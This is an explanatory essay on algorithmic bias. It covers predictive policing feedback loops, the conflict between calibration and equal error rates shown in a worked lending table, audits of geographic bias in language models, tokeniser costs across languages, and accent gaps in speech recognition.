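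The urn's results are worse if the crime rates differ even slightly. Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, practically all the patrols eventually go to B, which should get about 52% of them. But this can take a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records and the police make 100 visits a week, B's share of patrols takes about 13 years to reach 60% with average luck. The proof shows that the rule never corrects itself, but not that a city would notice a runaway effect within a few years. Rules that concentrate patrols on the places with the highest predictions, as PredPol's does, can distort the records much sooner.

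Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because residents can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. For the same two districts, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A 46.4% of patrols in the long run if reports and discoveries have equal weight, close to its correct share of 47.6%. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, A's share falls to 37.6%. These figures assume that reports match the true crime rates. If residents of one district distrust the police and report less, the reports add another skew.

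Ensign and colleagues also show that changing which records enter the software can prevent the loop. The basic idea is to account for how often officers visited each place. In the invented example, six discoveries in 60 visits and four in 40 both give a rate of 10%, so dividing by visits removes the false difference, while adding more weeks of uncorrected records does not.

### What researchers simulated and what they observed

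None of these studies observed the full feedback loop. The Oakland study combined real police records with an estimated local pattern of drug use and hypothetical patrols. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that targeted patrols would discover 20% more crime and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger difference between targeted places and the rest. As Lum points out, this result depends on the assumption that officers find more crime where they spend more time, not on the survey.

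The main field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed the trial's arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, so they had a stake in the result. Each day officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. The boxes came from either an algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random each day, and the officers did not know which.

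The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the target boxes and days when it did not. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but crime there was also higher, and the number of arrests per crime was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

The trial is good evidence that this algorithm did not make the racial pattern of arrests much worse than analysts did. It could not detect a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no guidance on whether the arrests themselves were biased. It also does not refute the Oakland study, because the Los Angeles software used burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report, rather than drug offences, which officers mostly have to discover. The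 trial was also a poor test for feedback loops, because crimes discovered on the algorithm's days entered police records that analysts could consult the next day, so a loop could have affected both kinds of map.

### When the label is accurate

Better measurement could in principle fix both the hospital's algorithm and the police software, because their labels understated how sick people were and how evenly crime was spread. The problem is harder when the label is accurate but the world it records is unjust.

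Suppose employers have long kept one group out of secure jobs. A lender gives loans to 1,000 people from this disadvantaged group and 1,000 from an advantaged group. 500 borrowers in the disadvantaged group and 200 in the advantaged group fail to repay, and the lender's records contain no mistakes. The groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group that fails to repay, are 50% and 20%. The lender trains a model that gives every borrower a high or low risk score.

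| | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 800 people, of whom 480 default | 200 people, of whom 120 default |
| Low scores | 200 people, of whom 20 default | 800 people, of whom 80 default |
| Default rate among high scores | 60% | 60% |
| Default rate among low scores | 10% | 10% |
| People who repay but had a high score | 320 of 500, or 64% | 80 of 800, or 10% |
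| People who default but had a low score | 20 of 500, or 4% | 80 of 200, or 40% |

The scores are calibrated, so a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. Yet the error rates are very unequal. A reliable borrower from the disadvantaged group is more than six times as likely to get a high score as one from the advantaged group.

The lender could instead require equal error rates, a standard that *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* and much other work call equalized odds. To match the advantaged group's rates of 10% and 40%, the model would have to give high scores to 50 of the 500 reliable borrowers in the disadvantaged group and 300 of the 500 defaulters. Of these 350 people, 86% default, compared with 60% of the advantaged group's high scorers. The scores would no longer be calibrated, because a high score would mean a different risk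 of default in each group.

No cleverer model can escape this conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved as much in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova independently proved a closely related result. The core of the argument is short. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people who default and y the average score of people who repay, with scores expressed as probabilities. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

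p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

and therefore

y = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − x)

Equal treatment requires both groups to have the same x for defaulters and the same y for reliable borrowers. But p ÷ (1 − p) is 1 when the base rate is 50% and 0.25 when it is 20%, so the equation can give both groups the same y only if 1 − x is zero. Every defaulter would then have a score of 100% and every reliable borrower a score of 0%. Calibration and equal error rates are therefore compatible only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and irreducible noise normally rules out perfect prediction.

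For predictions that are simply yes or no, Chouldechova's version is

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − false negative rate)

where v is the share of positive predictions that turn out to be right. In the lender's case v is 60% for both groups, and the formula gives the 64% and 10% in the table.

These proofs helped to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The software's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both statements could be true. The label was also a proxy, recording new arrests rather than new crimes, so policing may have caused some of the difference in base rates.

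Better information can narrow some gaps despite the impossibility result. If the lender's two scores meant default risks of 95% and 5%, the difference in false positive rates would shrink from 54 percentage points to 4. The result also leaves open which standard to give up. That choice depends partly on what a high score leads to. Being refused a loan harms the 320 reliable borrowers in the disadvantaged group, but if a high score led to free financial advice, the same errors would mostly benefit them.

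Perfect prediction would remove the mathematical conflict but not the injustice, as in the earlier case of a model that perfectly predicts the incomes of underpaid women. The lender would refuse exactly the 500 people in the disadvantaged group and the 200 in the advantaged group who were going to default, so discrimination by employers would still lead to far more refusals in the disadvantaged group. Changing the label would not help, because the label is accurate. The lender could change how it uses the prediction, such as by offering smaller repayments, or others could change the conditions that make people default.

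### Bias as departure from a norm

Whether the lender's perfect model is biased depends on which norm we apply. David Danks and Alex John London argued in 2017 that a biased algorithm deviates from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. In his book *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a similar general account, in which bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm.

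This account explains how people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is biased. The hospital's algorithm nearly met the norm that patients with equal scores should have equal costs, but it clearly broke the norm that they should be equally ill. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure, and that the real fault was the mismatch between the proxy and its target. A third norm is that places should go to the patients who would benefit most. Hospitals assume that these are the sickest patients, but nobody in the study measured each patient's benefit, so even the repaired algorithm might be biased by this norm.

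Meeting one norm can require breaking another. Danks and London point out that a developer may have good moral reasons to depart from a statistical standard. The lender would do this if it equalised error rates and accepted worse calibration. To fully judge whether a result is an error, one therefore has to specify what the model should have got right.

Researchers often leave the norm unstated. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 articles that mention bias into topics. Some articles treat bias as a technical matter of an algorithm's performance, some treat it as a social and ethical problem, and some deliberately introduce it as an adjustable statistical parameter. This variety is a problem when a paper shows that a model meets a statistical norm and readers conclude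 that the model is fair.

One objection is that this makes bias a matter of taste. If anyone may choose the norm, the hospital can choose cost and its critics can choose illness, and each can truthfully call the other's preferred algorithm biased.

The objection is partly wrong, because whether a model departs from a stated norm is a question of fact. People who disagree about whether error rates should be equal can still agree that 64% and 10% are not. The choice of norm is also less free than the objection assumes, because a system's purpose often supplies one. The hospital's programme existed to find patients with complex health needs, so its algorithm failed by the programme's own standard. The algorithm's manufacturer could accept this without adopting anyone else's politics. The hospital might answer that it also wanted to save money, but even then predicting avoidable costs would arguably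 have been a better choice, and an algorithm trained on that label selected one and a half times as many Black patients as one trained on total costs.

The objection is stronger in the lender's case because a lender exists to make loans that people repay, and a model that predicts repayment perfectly serves that purpose. Calling the model biased also requires the moral claim that people should not be denied loans because of past discrimination, even when the lender took no part in it. Kelly's requirement that the norm be genuine excludes arbitrary standards, such as a preference for surnames beginning with K, but it does not by itself show whether the moral claim is true.

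Moral disagreement still differs from a difference in taste, because people have to give reasons for moral claims and others can test those reasons. If someone says that the lender should share the cost of past discrimination, others can ask whether discrimination caused the difference in defaults, whether easier loans would help borrowers or leave them deeper in debt, and whether the speaker would apply the same principle to a group they liked less. Evidence can answer the first two questions. Any disagreement that remains is about what the lender owes its customers, which measuring the model again will not settle.

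## Errors across countries, languages and accents

Researchers who compare how AI treats different parts of the world also have to decide which norm a model should meet. An auditor who asks a chatbot for Chad's literacy rate can look up the answer. If the auditor asks whether people are smarter in Chad or Germany, the only possible objection to the reply is that the model should not have ranked nations by intelligence at all. Most of the questions in the largest recent audit have no correct answer, and its conclusion is among the most sweeping in the field.

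### Twenty million forced choices

For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) put 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. Each question asked which of two places was better or worse in some respect, for example "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The 311 kinds of comparison ranged from technology industries to bread and body odour. The places were 197 countries, American and Brazilian states, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

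The researchers asked about every pair twice, once in each order, because the model sometimes chose whichever place came first. For countries this took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison, or about 12 million in all. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model rejected it both times, and scored zero for that pair if the answers conflicted. Its total could range from −196 to 196.

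Chatbots usually avoid such questions. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world, it listed several criteria and several countries. So they instructed it to reply only with a place name and added, "You have to pick one." About 16% of the country comparisons still ended in ties or refusals. These were most common for insulting questions about ugliness, stupidity or laziness, and least common for topics such as safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that human feedback in post-training taught the model to avoid judging people's personal traits.

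The rankings often followed wealth. Every high-income country was in the top group for "smarter", and Chad came last. In the three cities, the model tended to rate people as more beautiful in neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents. The researchers propose five overlapping biases to explain such results.

| Bias | Proposed mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model learns most from text that is plentiful and easy to collect, much of it in English | France came first for bread, while sub-Saharan Africa ranked low despite its own baking traditions |
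| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | Rich countries ranked high for "smarter" |
| Averaging | The model reduces many sources to one popular impression | Iran came first for poetry, probably through the fame of poets such as Rumi |
| Trope | The model repeats stereotypes too mild for safety training to block | Costa Rica, with its slogan "pura vida", came first for "vibes" |
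| Proxy | The model replaces a vague quality with something people measure | The United States and Israel ranked high for entrepreneurial spirit, perhaps because they attract much venture capital |

Kerche and colleagues conclude that bias is "not a correctable anomaly but an intrinsic feature of generative AI". In its announcement of the research, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, the University of Oxford says more mildly that the biases are not errors "that can simply be corrected".

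### From a ranking to a claim about all models

The audit is good evidence that this model consistently favoured rich and Western places on many questions when it had to choose. Repeating a question produced the same answer 97% of the time. But the rankings are a poor measure of how strong the preferences were, partly because the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to 0.1. This in effect raises the probability of each option to the tenth power and then rescales the results to add up to one.

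Suppose a model at the ordinary temperature of 1 chooses one country over any other 60% of the time, whatever order the two appear in. That country would score about 39 out of 196. At a temperature of 0.1, the model would choose it 98% of the time, and it would score about 189. A low temperature can therefore make a mild preference produce almost the same ranking as an overwhelming one.

Forcing the model to choose creates a similar difficulty, because ordinary users often get a list of considerations instead of a winner. Kerche and colleagues defend their method by arguing that many people use the model through the same programming interface, which makes these answers part of its public use. They acknowledge that forcing a choice suppresses nuance and can hide the effects of a developer's attempts to reduce bias. All the questions were in English, so the audit cannot show whether the model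 would rank countries differently in Arabic or Portuguese.

The researchers say the five biases are their interpretation, and they did not test them statistically. In its current form, the scheme is too flexible to be proved wrong. It can attribute both Western Sahara's last place for musicians and Iran's first place for poetry to scarce text, since one famous association can dominate when there are few others. A researcher could test the scheme by counting how often each country appears in a public dataset, and with which words, and then predicting its rank before asking the model.

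OpenAI does not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can examine what GPT-4o-mini learned from. The model's answers alone cannot show whether skewed data or structures of power caused its errors. If it ranks a country low for intelligence, the country may rarely appear in web text alongside words for cleverness. Or the company may have employed no testers there who would have objected, or the people who rated answers in post-training may have shared the prejudice. Each of these could explain the ranking, and several may be true at once. Telling them apart would require a controlled experiment or access to the training data, which researchers had for LAION-400M.

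The claim that the bias is intrinsic goes furthest beyond the evidence. Kerche and colleagues studied one small model, checked its similarity to the larger GPT-4o on a single question, and tried no repairs, so they cannot show that repairs would fail. Any model trained on text from an unequal world will plausibly keep some trace of the inequality, but developers can probably change the size of that trace. The researchers assume this in their own proposals. They recommend publishing results by region, giving more weight to local sources, and paying communities to digitise their archives. They expect these measures to reduce harm without removing its causes.

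If post-training produced the refusals, they also suggest that developers have some control. But a refusal may only hide a preference, as happened with dialect prejudice in text.

Kerche and colleagues say they aimed to show how power and social relations shape the model's answers, not to fix those answers with more data or better metrics. This is a fair response to the complaint that they offer no technical solution, but it is not evidence that none exists. The audit also did not measure anyone's power, so the link between power and the rankings rests on the historical scholarship they cite about who made the world's maps and encyclopaedias, not on the 20.3 million answers.

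### Questions about places that have correct answers

*WorldBench* (2024), by Mazda Moayeri, Elham Tabassi and Soheil Feizi, asked language models for national statistics, such as population and carbon dioxide emissions, and compared the answers with World Bank figures. Across 20 models and 11 statistics, error rates were about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. Some of this gap may come from the World Bank figures themselves, because official statistics for poor countries are often incomplete or uncertain. If two sources give different literacy rates for a country, a model that learned the one the World Bank doesn't use will be marked wrong.

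Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, asked models some questions that have correct answers and some that do not. They gave the models a place's coordinates and address, with a list of what was nearby, and asked for a rating between 0.0 and 9.9 on a topic such as population density. They compared the ratings with the true values using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when both put the places in the same order. The highest correlations were 0.89 for average temperature, 0.85 for infant mortality and 0.84 for population density, so the models contained a good deal of accurate information about the whole world, including its poor regions.

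The researchers also asked the models to rate residents' attractiveness, morality and intelligence. They argued that an unbiased model should give every place the same rating, give random ratings or refuse. Instead, the ratings rose with the infant survival rate, which they used as a proxy for living standards, with correlations of up to 0.70. Models consistently rated people in Africa as less attractive than people in Europe.

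A simple shortage of information is unlikely to explain this result. A model with no information about the people of a region should err at random, rating some places too high and others too low. These errors all went in the same direction, and the models evidently had information about which places were poor. They seem to have used poverty, or words associated with it, as a proxy for personal qualities. More text about a region might therefore help little if it described the same poverty.

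To compare models, Manvi and colleagues calculated

bias score = correlation with living standards × average distance of the ratings from their mean × (share of questions answered)²

If the correlation is 0.7, the ratings lie one point from their mean on average, and the model answers every question, the score is 0.7. If the model refuses half the questions and otherwise behaves the same, the score falls to 0.175. Refusing questions therefore improves the score a lot. This makes sense for questions nobody should answer, but it can make a model look less skewed when its remaining answers are just as skewed.

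The scores varied widely, and GPT-4 Turbo was significantly less biased than Google's Gemini Pro. Both models are now old, but they show that bias could differ greatly between models of the same period, which matters to whether it is intrinsic. Manvi and colleagues also found some support for the milder claim that a little bias always remains. When they averaged all the ratings a model might give, weighted by probability, they found signs of bias that its single most likely rating could hide. They concluded that all language models are probably biased to some degree.

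Differences also exist within rich countries. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties, based on census figures, local news and local Reddit forums. The best model answered 56.8% of the narrative questions correctly, and none reached 15.5% on the numerical ones. Larger models did not reliably do better.

Giving a model web search is a rough test of whether missing information causes its errors. Search raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini by 13.6% but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT models by 11.4%, so the effect depended on how each system used the results. This is only weak evidence against the view that skewed training data causes the errors, because search engines index county newsletters and small forums poorly. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and newer ones may search better.

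A later study by two of the same researchers, *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), used more than 12,000 questions to compare how models did on urban and rural areas. Models did better on urban areas when the questions came from news, but better on rural areas when they came from social media. The researchers attribute the rural disadvantage to a "poverty of data" and the urban one to a "poverty of precision", because models struggled with the slang and tangled conversations of dense cities.

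Cities usually have more text and more paying customers, so on a simple version of either the data view or the power view, they should do better throughout. But the urban and rural questions came from different posts, and the urban ones may just have been harder. To rule this out, Gao and Thebault-Spieker would have to compare posts with similar amounts of slang and conversations of similar length, much as the face researchers matched photographs on hair.

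### The wealth of a language's speakers

Languages offer a better test of the power view than countries or counties do, because there are thousands of them and the number of speakers does not determine their wealth. Damián Blasi, Antonios Anastasopoulos and Graham Neubig made the best-known comparison in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2022). They collected published results for tasks such as translation, question answering and speech synthesis, and expressed performance in each language as a share of the best that anyone could expect. They then calculated an average for the whole world in which the weight of a language was proportional to

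(number of speakers)^τ

Setting τ = 1 gives every speaker equal weight, while τ = 0 gives every language equal weight. Suppose a tool scores 0.9 for a language with 900 million speakers, 0.6 for one with 90 million and 0.1 for one with 10 million. Its average is about 0.87 with τ = 1 and 0.53 with τ = 0. A company could truthfully advertise the higher figure even though the tool is nearly useless in one of the three languages.

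Blasi and colleagues also found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the amount of research on it better than the number of speakers did. This is close to what the power view predicts, since researchers who only wanted to help as many people as possible would let the number of speakers guide which languages they studied.

The economic comparison still does not adequately test the power view, because it was about research attention, which is only one influence on errors. Languages with wealthier speakers also tend to have more text for AI systems to learn from.

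Comparing only languages with equal amounts of text would remove that difference, but it would exclude any effect wealth has by increasing the amount of text. Researchers should therefore also compare languages without this restriction to estimate the total effect of wealth, although other differences between languages may distort that estimate.

The field has also changed since 2022. A chatbot now learns many languages from one large collection of text, without a separate research programme for each, so the number of publications about a language may matter less. Benchmarks have changed more slowly. *AfriVox*, by Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, describes African languages, and the accents of people who speak English or French as a second language, as "dramatically underrepresented" in benchmarks for speech models.

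### How splitting text makes some languages cost more

A language can be at a disadvantage before a model is trained, because of how its text is split up. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens, which are pieces taken from a fixed list. Engineers usually build this list from a sample of text. They start with single characters or bytes (the small units in which computers store text), join the pair that most often occurs side by side, add the result to the list, and repeat until the list is full. In mostly English text, "t" and "h" join early, and "th" soon joins with "e". A common English word becomes a single token, while a word in a language that is rare in the sample remains in many pieces.

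In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues compared translations of the same text and found that one language could need up to 15 times as many tokens as another. The differences persisted even for tokenisers designed for many languages.

This matters because companies often charge by the token and models can process only a limited number at once. Suppose a page takes 500 tokens in English and 2,500 in another language. Speakers of that language pay five times as much per page and wait longer. A model with a limit of 100,000 tokens can process 200 pages of English but only 40 in the other language. None of this is itself an error, but a model that can process only the first 40 pages of a long contract will make mistakes about the rest.

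The mix of languages in the sample affects the list of tokens, which supports the view that the errors come from skewed data. But the sample is separate from the text that trains the model, and engineers could balance its languages or lengthen the list without collecting more text. Balancing the sample would, however, leave fewer places on a list of the same length for English.

Splitting all text into bytes would avoid the sample, but it would not treat languages equally. Petrov and colleagues found that models working with single characters or bytes could still need more than four times as many units for one language as for another. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a letter of the Devanagari script, used for Hindi, three. The designers of UTF-8, which dates from 1992, kept the one-byte codes so that existing files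 in plain English would still work. This gap between languages comes from a reasonable engineering decision about compatibility, which favoured people who already had such files.

### The same words in different accents

Speech allows an unusually clean comparison, because people with different accents can say exactly the same words. The usual measure is the word error rate:

(words replaced + words missed + words added) ÷ words spoken

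In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues published a test of speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. To check whether differences in grammar and vocabulary explained the gap, the researchers also compared short phrases that speakers from both groups happened to say in identical words. The gap was about as large, so the systems were failing on pronunciation and rhythm.

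Comparing recordings of the same words did not change the gap in speech recognition, whereas matching photographs on hair had removed most of the gap in missed matches between men and women. The speech comparison could not show why the systems handled some pronunciations badly, but Koenecke and colleagues thought the likely cause was too little recorded speech from Black people in the training data. All five systems have since changed, so the figures describe earlier versions.

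DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested a prediction of the power view more directly. They used recordings of 2,713 people from 171 countries, all reading the same 69-word paragraph, and had services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft transcribe them in 2021. Their measure was word information lost, which is 0 for a perfect transcript and 1 for a useless one:

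1 − H² ÷ [(H + S + D) × (H + S + I)]

H is the number of correct words, S the number replaced, D the number missed and I the number added. If a service gets 60 of the 69 words right, replaces six and misses three, the score is about 0.21.

People whose first language was English had scores 0.14 lower on average. The difference was 0.17 for Google, 0.14 for Amazon and 0.11 for Microsoft. Google offered 16 regional settings for English, such as Nigerian and Indian, and the researchers tried them all. Even when they kept the best transcript for each speaker, which no user could do without already knowing the right words, the difference for Google was still 0.14.

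The researchers then tested whether results differed for speakers from member countries of NATO, the military alliance led by the United States. Speakers born in a NATO country other than the United States got better transcripts from all three services, even after accounting for age, sex, the age at which they began to speak English, how they learned it, whether their first language was Germanic, and time spent in English-speaking countries. On Amazon's service, a speaker with an expected score of 0.25 would have scored about 0.19 if born in one of these countries (lower is better). The advantage was roughly the same as starting English six to ten years earlier.

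DiChristofano and colleagues read this as evidence that the services work better for people closer to American power. The association is real, but NATO membership reflects more than closeness to American power. In 2022 nearly all the members were European, and many of their inhabitants speak non-Germanic languages related to English, or learned English from teachers and films that used an American or British accent. The comparison also did not control for income or the amount of speech from each country in the companies' training data.

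*Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, used recordings from the same archive to test later systems on 12 varieties of English, and the average error rate was highest for Korean speakers. South Korea is a wealthy ally of the United States outside NATO, so geopolitical closeness and purchasing power evidently do not guarantee good results. However, Korean is also very different from English, and the error rate might have been even higher if its speakers were poor. Separating these influences would require comparing speakers whose languages are equally distant from English but whose countries differ in wealth and alliances.

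### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

Amazon has said that its voice assistant will understand accents better as more people speak to it. DiChristofano and colleagues doubt this, because people may stop using a product that misunderstands them, which would leave the company collecting even less of their speech. This account is consistent with both the data view and the power view.

Metzger and colleagues ran 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared the accent that had the highest average error rate with mainstream American English, or in one case with standard southern British English. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two sets. In one of these, the British and Irish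 recordings, it widened again in the last few systems, and the newest system's gap was back at the historical average.

They also averaged the increases in word error rate across all cases in which a later system did worse than an earlier one. The table gives these averages in percentage points.

| Recordings | Accent with most errors | Average increase for that accent | Average increase for the standard accent |
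|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read aloud | Vietnamese | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| British and Irish accents | Irish | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Short sentences, list 1 | Nkore (a Ugandan language) | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Short sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.4 | 2.6 |

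The setbacks were larger for the less common accent in every row, and the difference was significant in all but the Speech Accent Archive and the British and Irish recordings. Metzger and colleagues blame the benchmarks. Developers had run 61 tests of these systems on standard datasets, and only 12 used a dataset that deliberately included several accents. Every dataset included mainstream American English. A developer would therefore notice at once if a new system did worse on American speech, but could release one that did much worse on Ugandan speech without knowing it. Branford and Kraft describe this mechanism.

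The explanation is convincing up to a point, but several features of the study exaggerate the contrast. Choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gap larger than it is for most speakers. Error rates that are already high can also change more than rates close to zero, so some of the difference in setbacks would appear even if developers tested all accents equally. For the spontaneous recordings, the study used a single recording by one of the researchers as the baseline. With only 16 systems, a significance test could easily miss a moderate narrowing of the gap.

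The systems were also separate products rather than successive versions of one. One of the worst setbacks, an increase of 65 points for Nkore speakers, came with Meta's MMS, whose developers had used no tests aimed at accents. But they had also built MMS to recognise more than 1,000 languages, which could itself have hurt its English. To separate these causes, two teams could develop the same model from the same data, with only one team seeing results for each accent before choosing the version to release.

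In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham tested ten systems on more than 300 varieties of English. They found that the relative disadvantage of second-language speakers grew as models became larger and better at recognising native speakers. This relative gap can grow even when recognition improves for everyone. For example, if error rates fell from 10% to 4% for native speakers and from 20% to 12% for second-language speakers, the difference would shrink from 10 points to 8, but the second-language error rate would go from twice the native rate to three times it. A person dictating a letter cares mostly about the 12% error rate, but someone competing with native speakers for work that depends on dictation may care more about the ratio.

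### Accents and the answers people receive

Newer audio models respond directly to speech, so a person's accent could affect the advice they get as well as which words the program recognises. *VIBE* (2026) tested this with real recordings and open-ended tasks, then repeated the test on a second collection with different first languages and sentences. In the second collection, the average score on VIBE's scale of accent bias was 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed candidates. The models ranked similarly for bias in both collections, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The second collection had only 24 speakers, so one person's voice could have had a large effect on the results, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance because it appeared in two separate sets of recordings.

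*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found much weaker effects. A language model compared replies to the same requests spoken in six accents and picked the best and worst reply in each group. It picked the reply to the Eastern European accent as worst in 52 of 238 groups and the reply to the Chinese accent in 45, while random choices would have given about 40 each. No accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. In 88% of paired comparisons, the replies were equally respectful. One model, LFM2-Audio, varied more in how helpful it was, helping southern British speakers most and Eastern Europeans least.

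The two studies used different models and measured different things, so they do not contradict each other. *VIBE* measured how much answers changed with the accent, and an answer can change without getting worse. If a model recommends nursing to one speaker and engineering to another, a judge who reads each reply separately may find both polite and helpful. The bias can be seen only by comparing the answers that many different speakers get to the same question.

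## Is "flawed AI" a useful diagnosis?

People who call an AI system flawed usually mean that it has a fixable defect that keeps it from doing what it should. Two people can agree about every error a system makes and still disagree about this diagnosis. One may deny that repair is possible, as Kerche and colleagues did when they called bias intrinsic to generative AI, while the other may think nothing is broken because the system does exactly what its owners want.

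### What counts as a malfunction

A thing can malfunction only if it has a function, so a stone that fails to show the time is not a faulty clock. On the simplest account, a tool's function is whatever its designers meant it to do. This account is often good enough, but buyers use software in ways its designers never planned, and designers sometimes attempt a task that no tool could perform.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, describe artefacts as parts of use plans and reject the idea that function alone makes an artefact what it is. *Developing plans of use* describes a plan as a series of considered actions for reaching a goal. The plan for a smoke alarm might be to fix it to the ceiling, test it every month and leave the house when it sounds. According to the chapter *Use plans*, engineers design and communicate such plans, and anyone can judge a plan by whether it is effective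 and efficient. The plan can therefore be at fault even when the object works as described, for example if the instructions tell people to hang the alarm above the toaster.

The British management consultant Stafford Beer disregarded intentions, arguing that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in claiming that its purpose is something it constantly fails to do. He gave the example of a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before his garage could fix the old ones. The company may have seen this as a system for keeping little money tied up in parts, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them.

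These accounts lead to different verdicts on a British exam scandal described in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). In 2014 the BBC found that some foreign students were having other people sit their English tests. The testing company, ETS, then used voice recognition to look for cheats. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas without first getting an expert opinion on the evidence. Experts later estimated the error rate at 1% to 30%, which would mean that between about 340 and 10,200 of the tests classified as invalid were misclassified.

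If the software's function was what its designers intended, to find cheats, then every false accusation was a malfunction. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, much of the fault lay in the Home Office's plan, which was to cancel visas after a voice match with no check in between. Beer would have looked at the company, the ministry and the appeals together. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, only some of them by disproving the allegation. In his view, if the whole arrangement regularly removed people who could not prove their innocence, that was its purpose, and false accusations were part of how it normally worked.

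Beer's slogan was about constant failure, and he accepted that observers impute purposes to systems. From his rail journeys he concluded that the purpose of a noisy local train was to stop him working or smoking, and he admitted that such examples might be absurd. Taken more literally than he meant it, the slogan would make malfunction impossible, since the purpose of an alarm that never sounds would be to stay silent. The slogan is a good reason to ask what an organisation tolerates year after year, but it cannot show that anybody wanted the result.

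### What the diagnosis leaves out

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made the best-known case against the diagnosis in a 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that biased systems do harm, but argue that treating bias as a computational puzzle draws attention to what engineers can measure and adjust, and away from whether anyone should build the system at all. They argue that it also distracts people from the gap between the private gains from automation and its harm to society.

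The sociologist Ruha Benjamin objects to the word "glitch". In *Race After Technology* (2019), she discusses a navigation app that read "Malcolm X Boulevard" aloud as "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". An engineer could quickly correct this and forget it, but Benjamin treats such a glitch as evidence of how the system operates and, in this case, of who was absent when the company built and tested the app. One mispronounced street name is weak evidence of who was absent, because a program that correctly reads "Louis X" as "Louis Ten" could easily make the same mistake whoever built it. Many glitches that affect the same people would be much stronger evidence.

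A more philosophical objection is that no unflawed version exists. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) argues that people who want to fix bias assume a single correct description of reality from which the system has deviated. This argument is persuasive for a system that ranks job applicants by "potential", but it is too general. A scan either shows a tumour or does not, and a doctor can call a missed tumour an error without a complete and final description of the world. *Automating Ambiguity* also asks what the supposedly bias-free tool will be used for, a question that remains even when everyone agrees on the right answers.

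### What researchers count as bias

If Powles and Nissenbaum are right that the diagnosis narrows attention, we would expect research on bias to concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviews 189 papers published over ten years at four leading venues. Gender appeared in 151 of them (79.9%), race or ethnicity in 30.2% and nationality in 13.2%. Some researchers said they had chosen gender because large labelled datasets existed. Of the 151 papers, 138 treated gender as binary, and in 114 of these the researchers named that as a limitation, often attributing it to a lack of other data.

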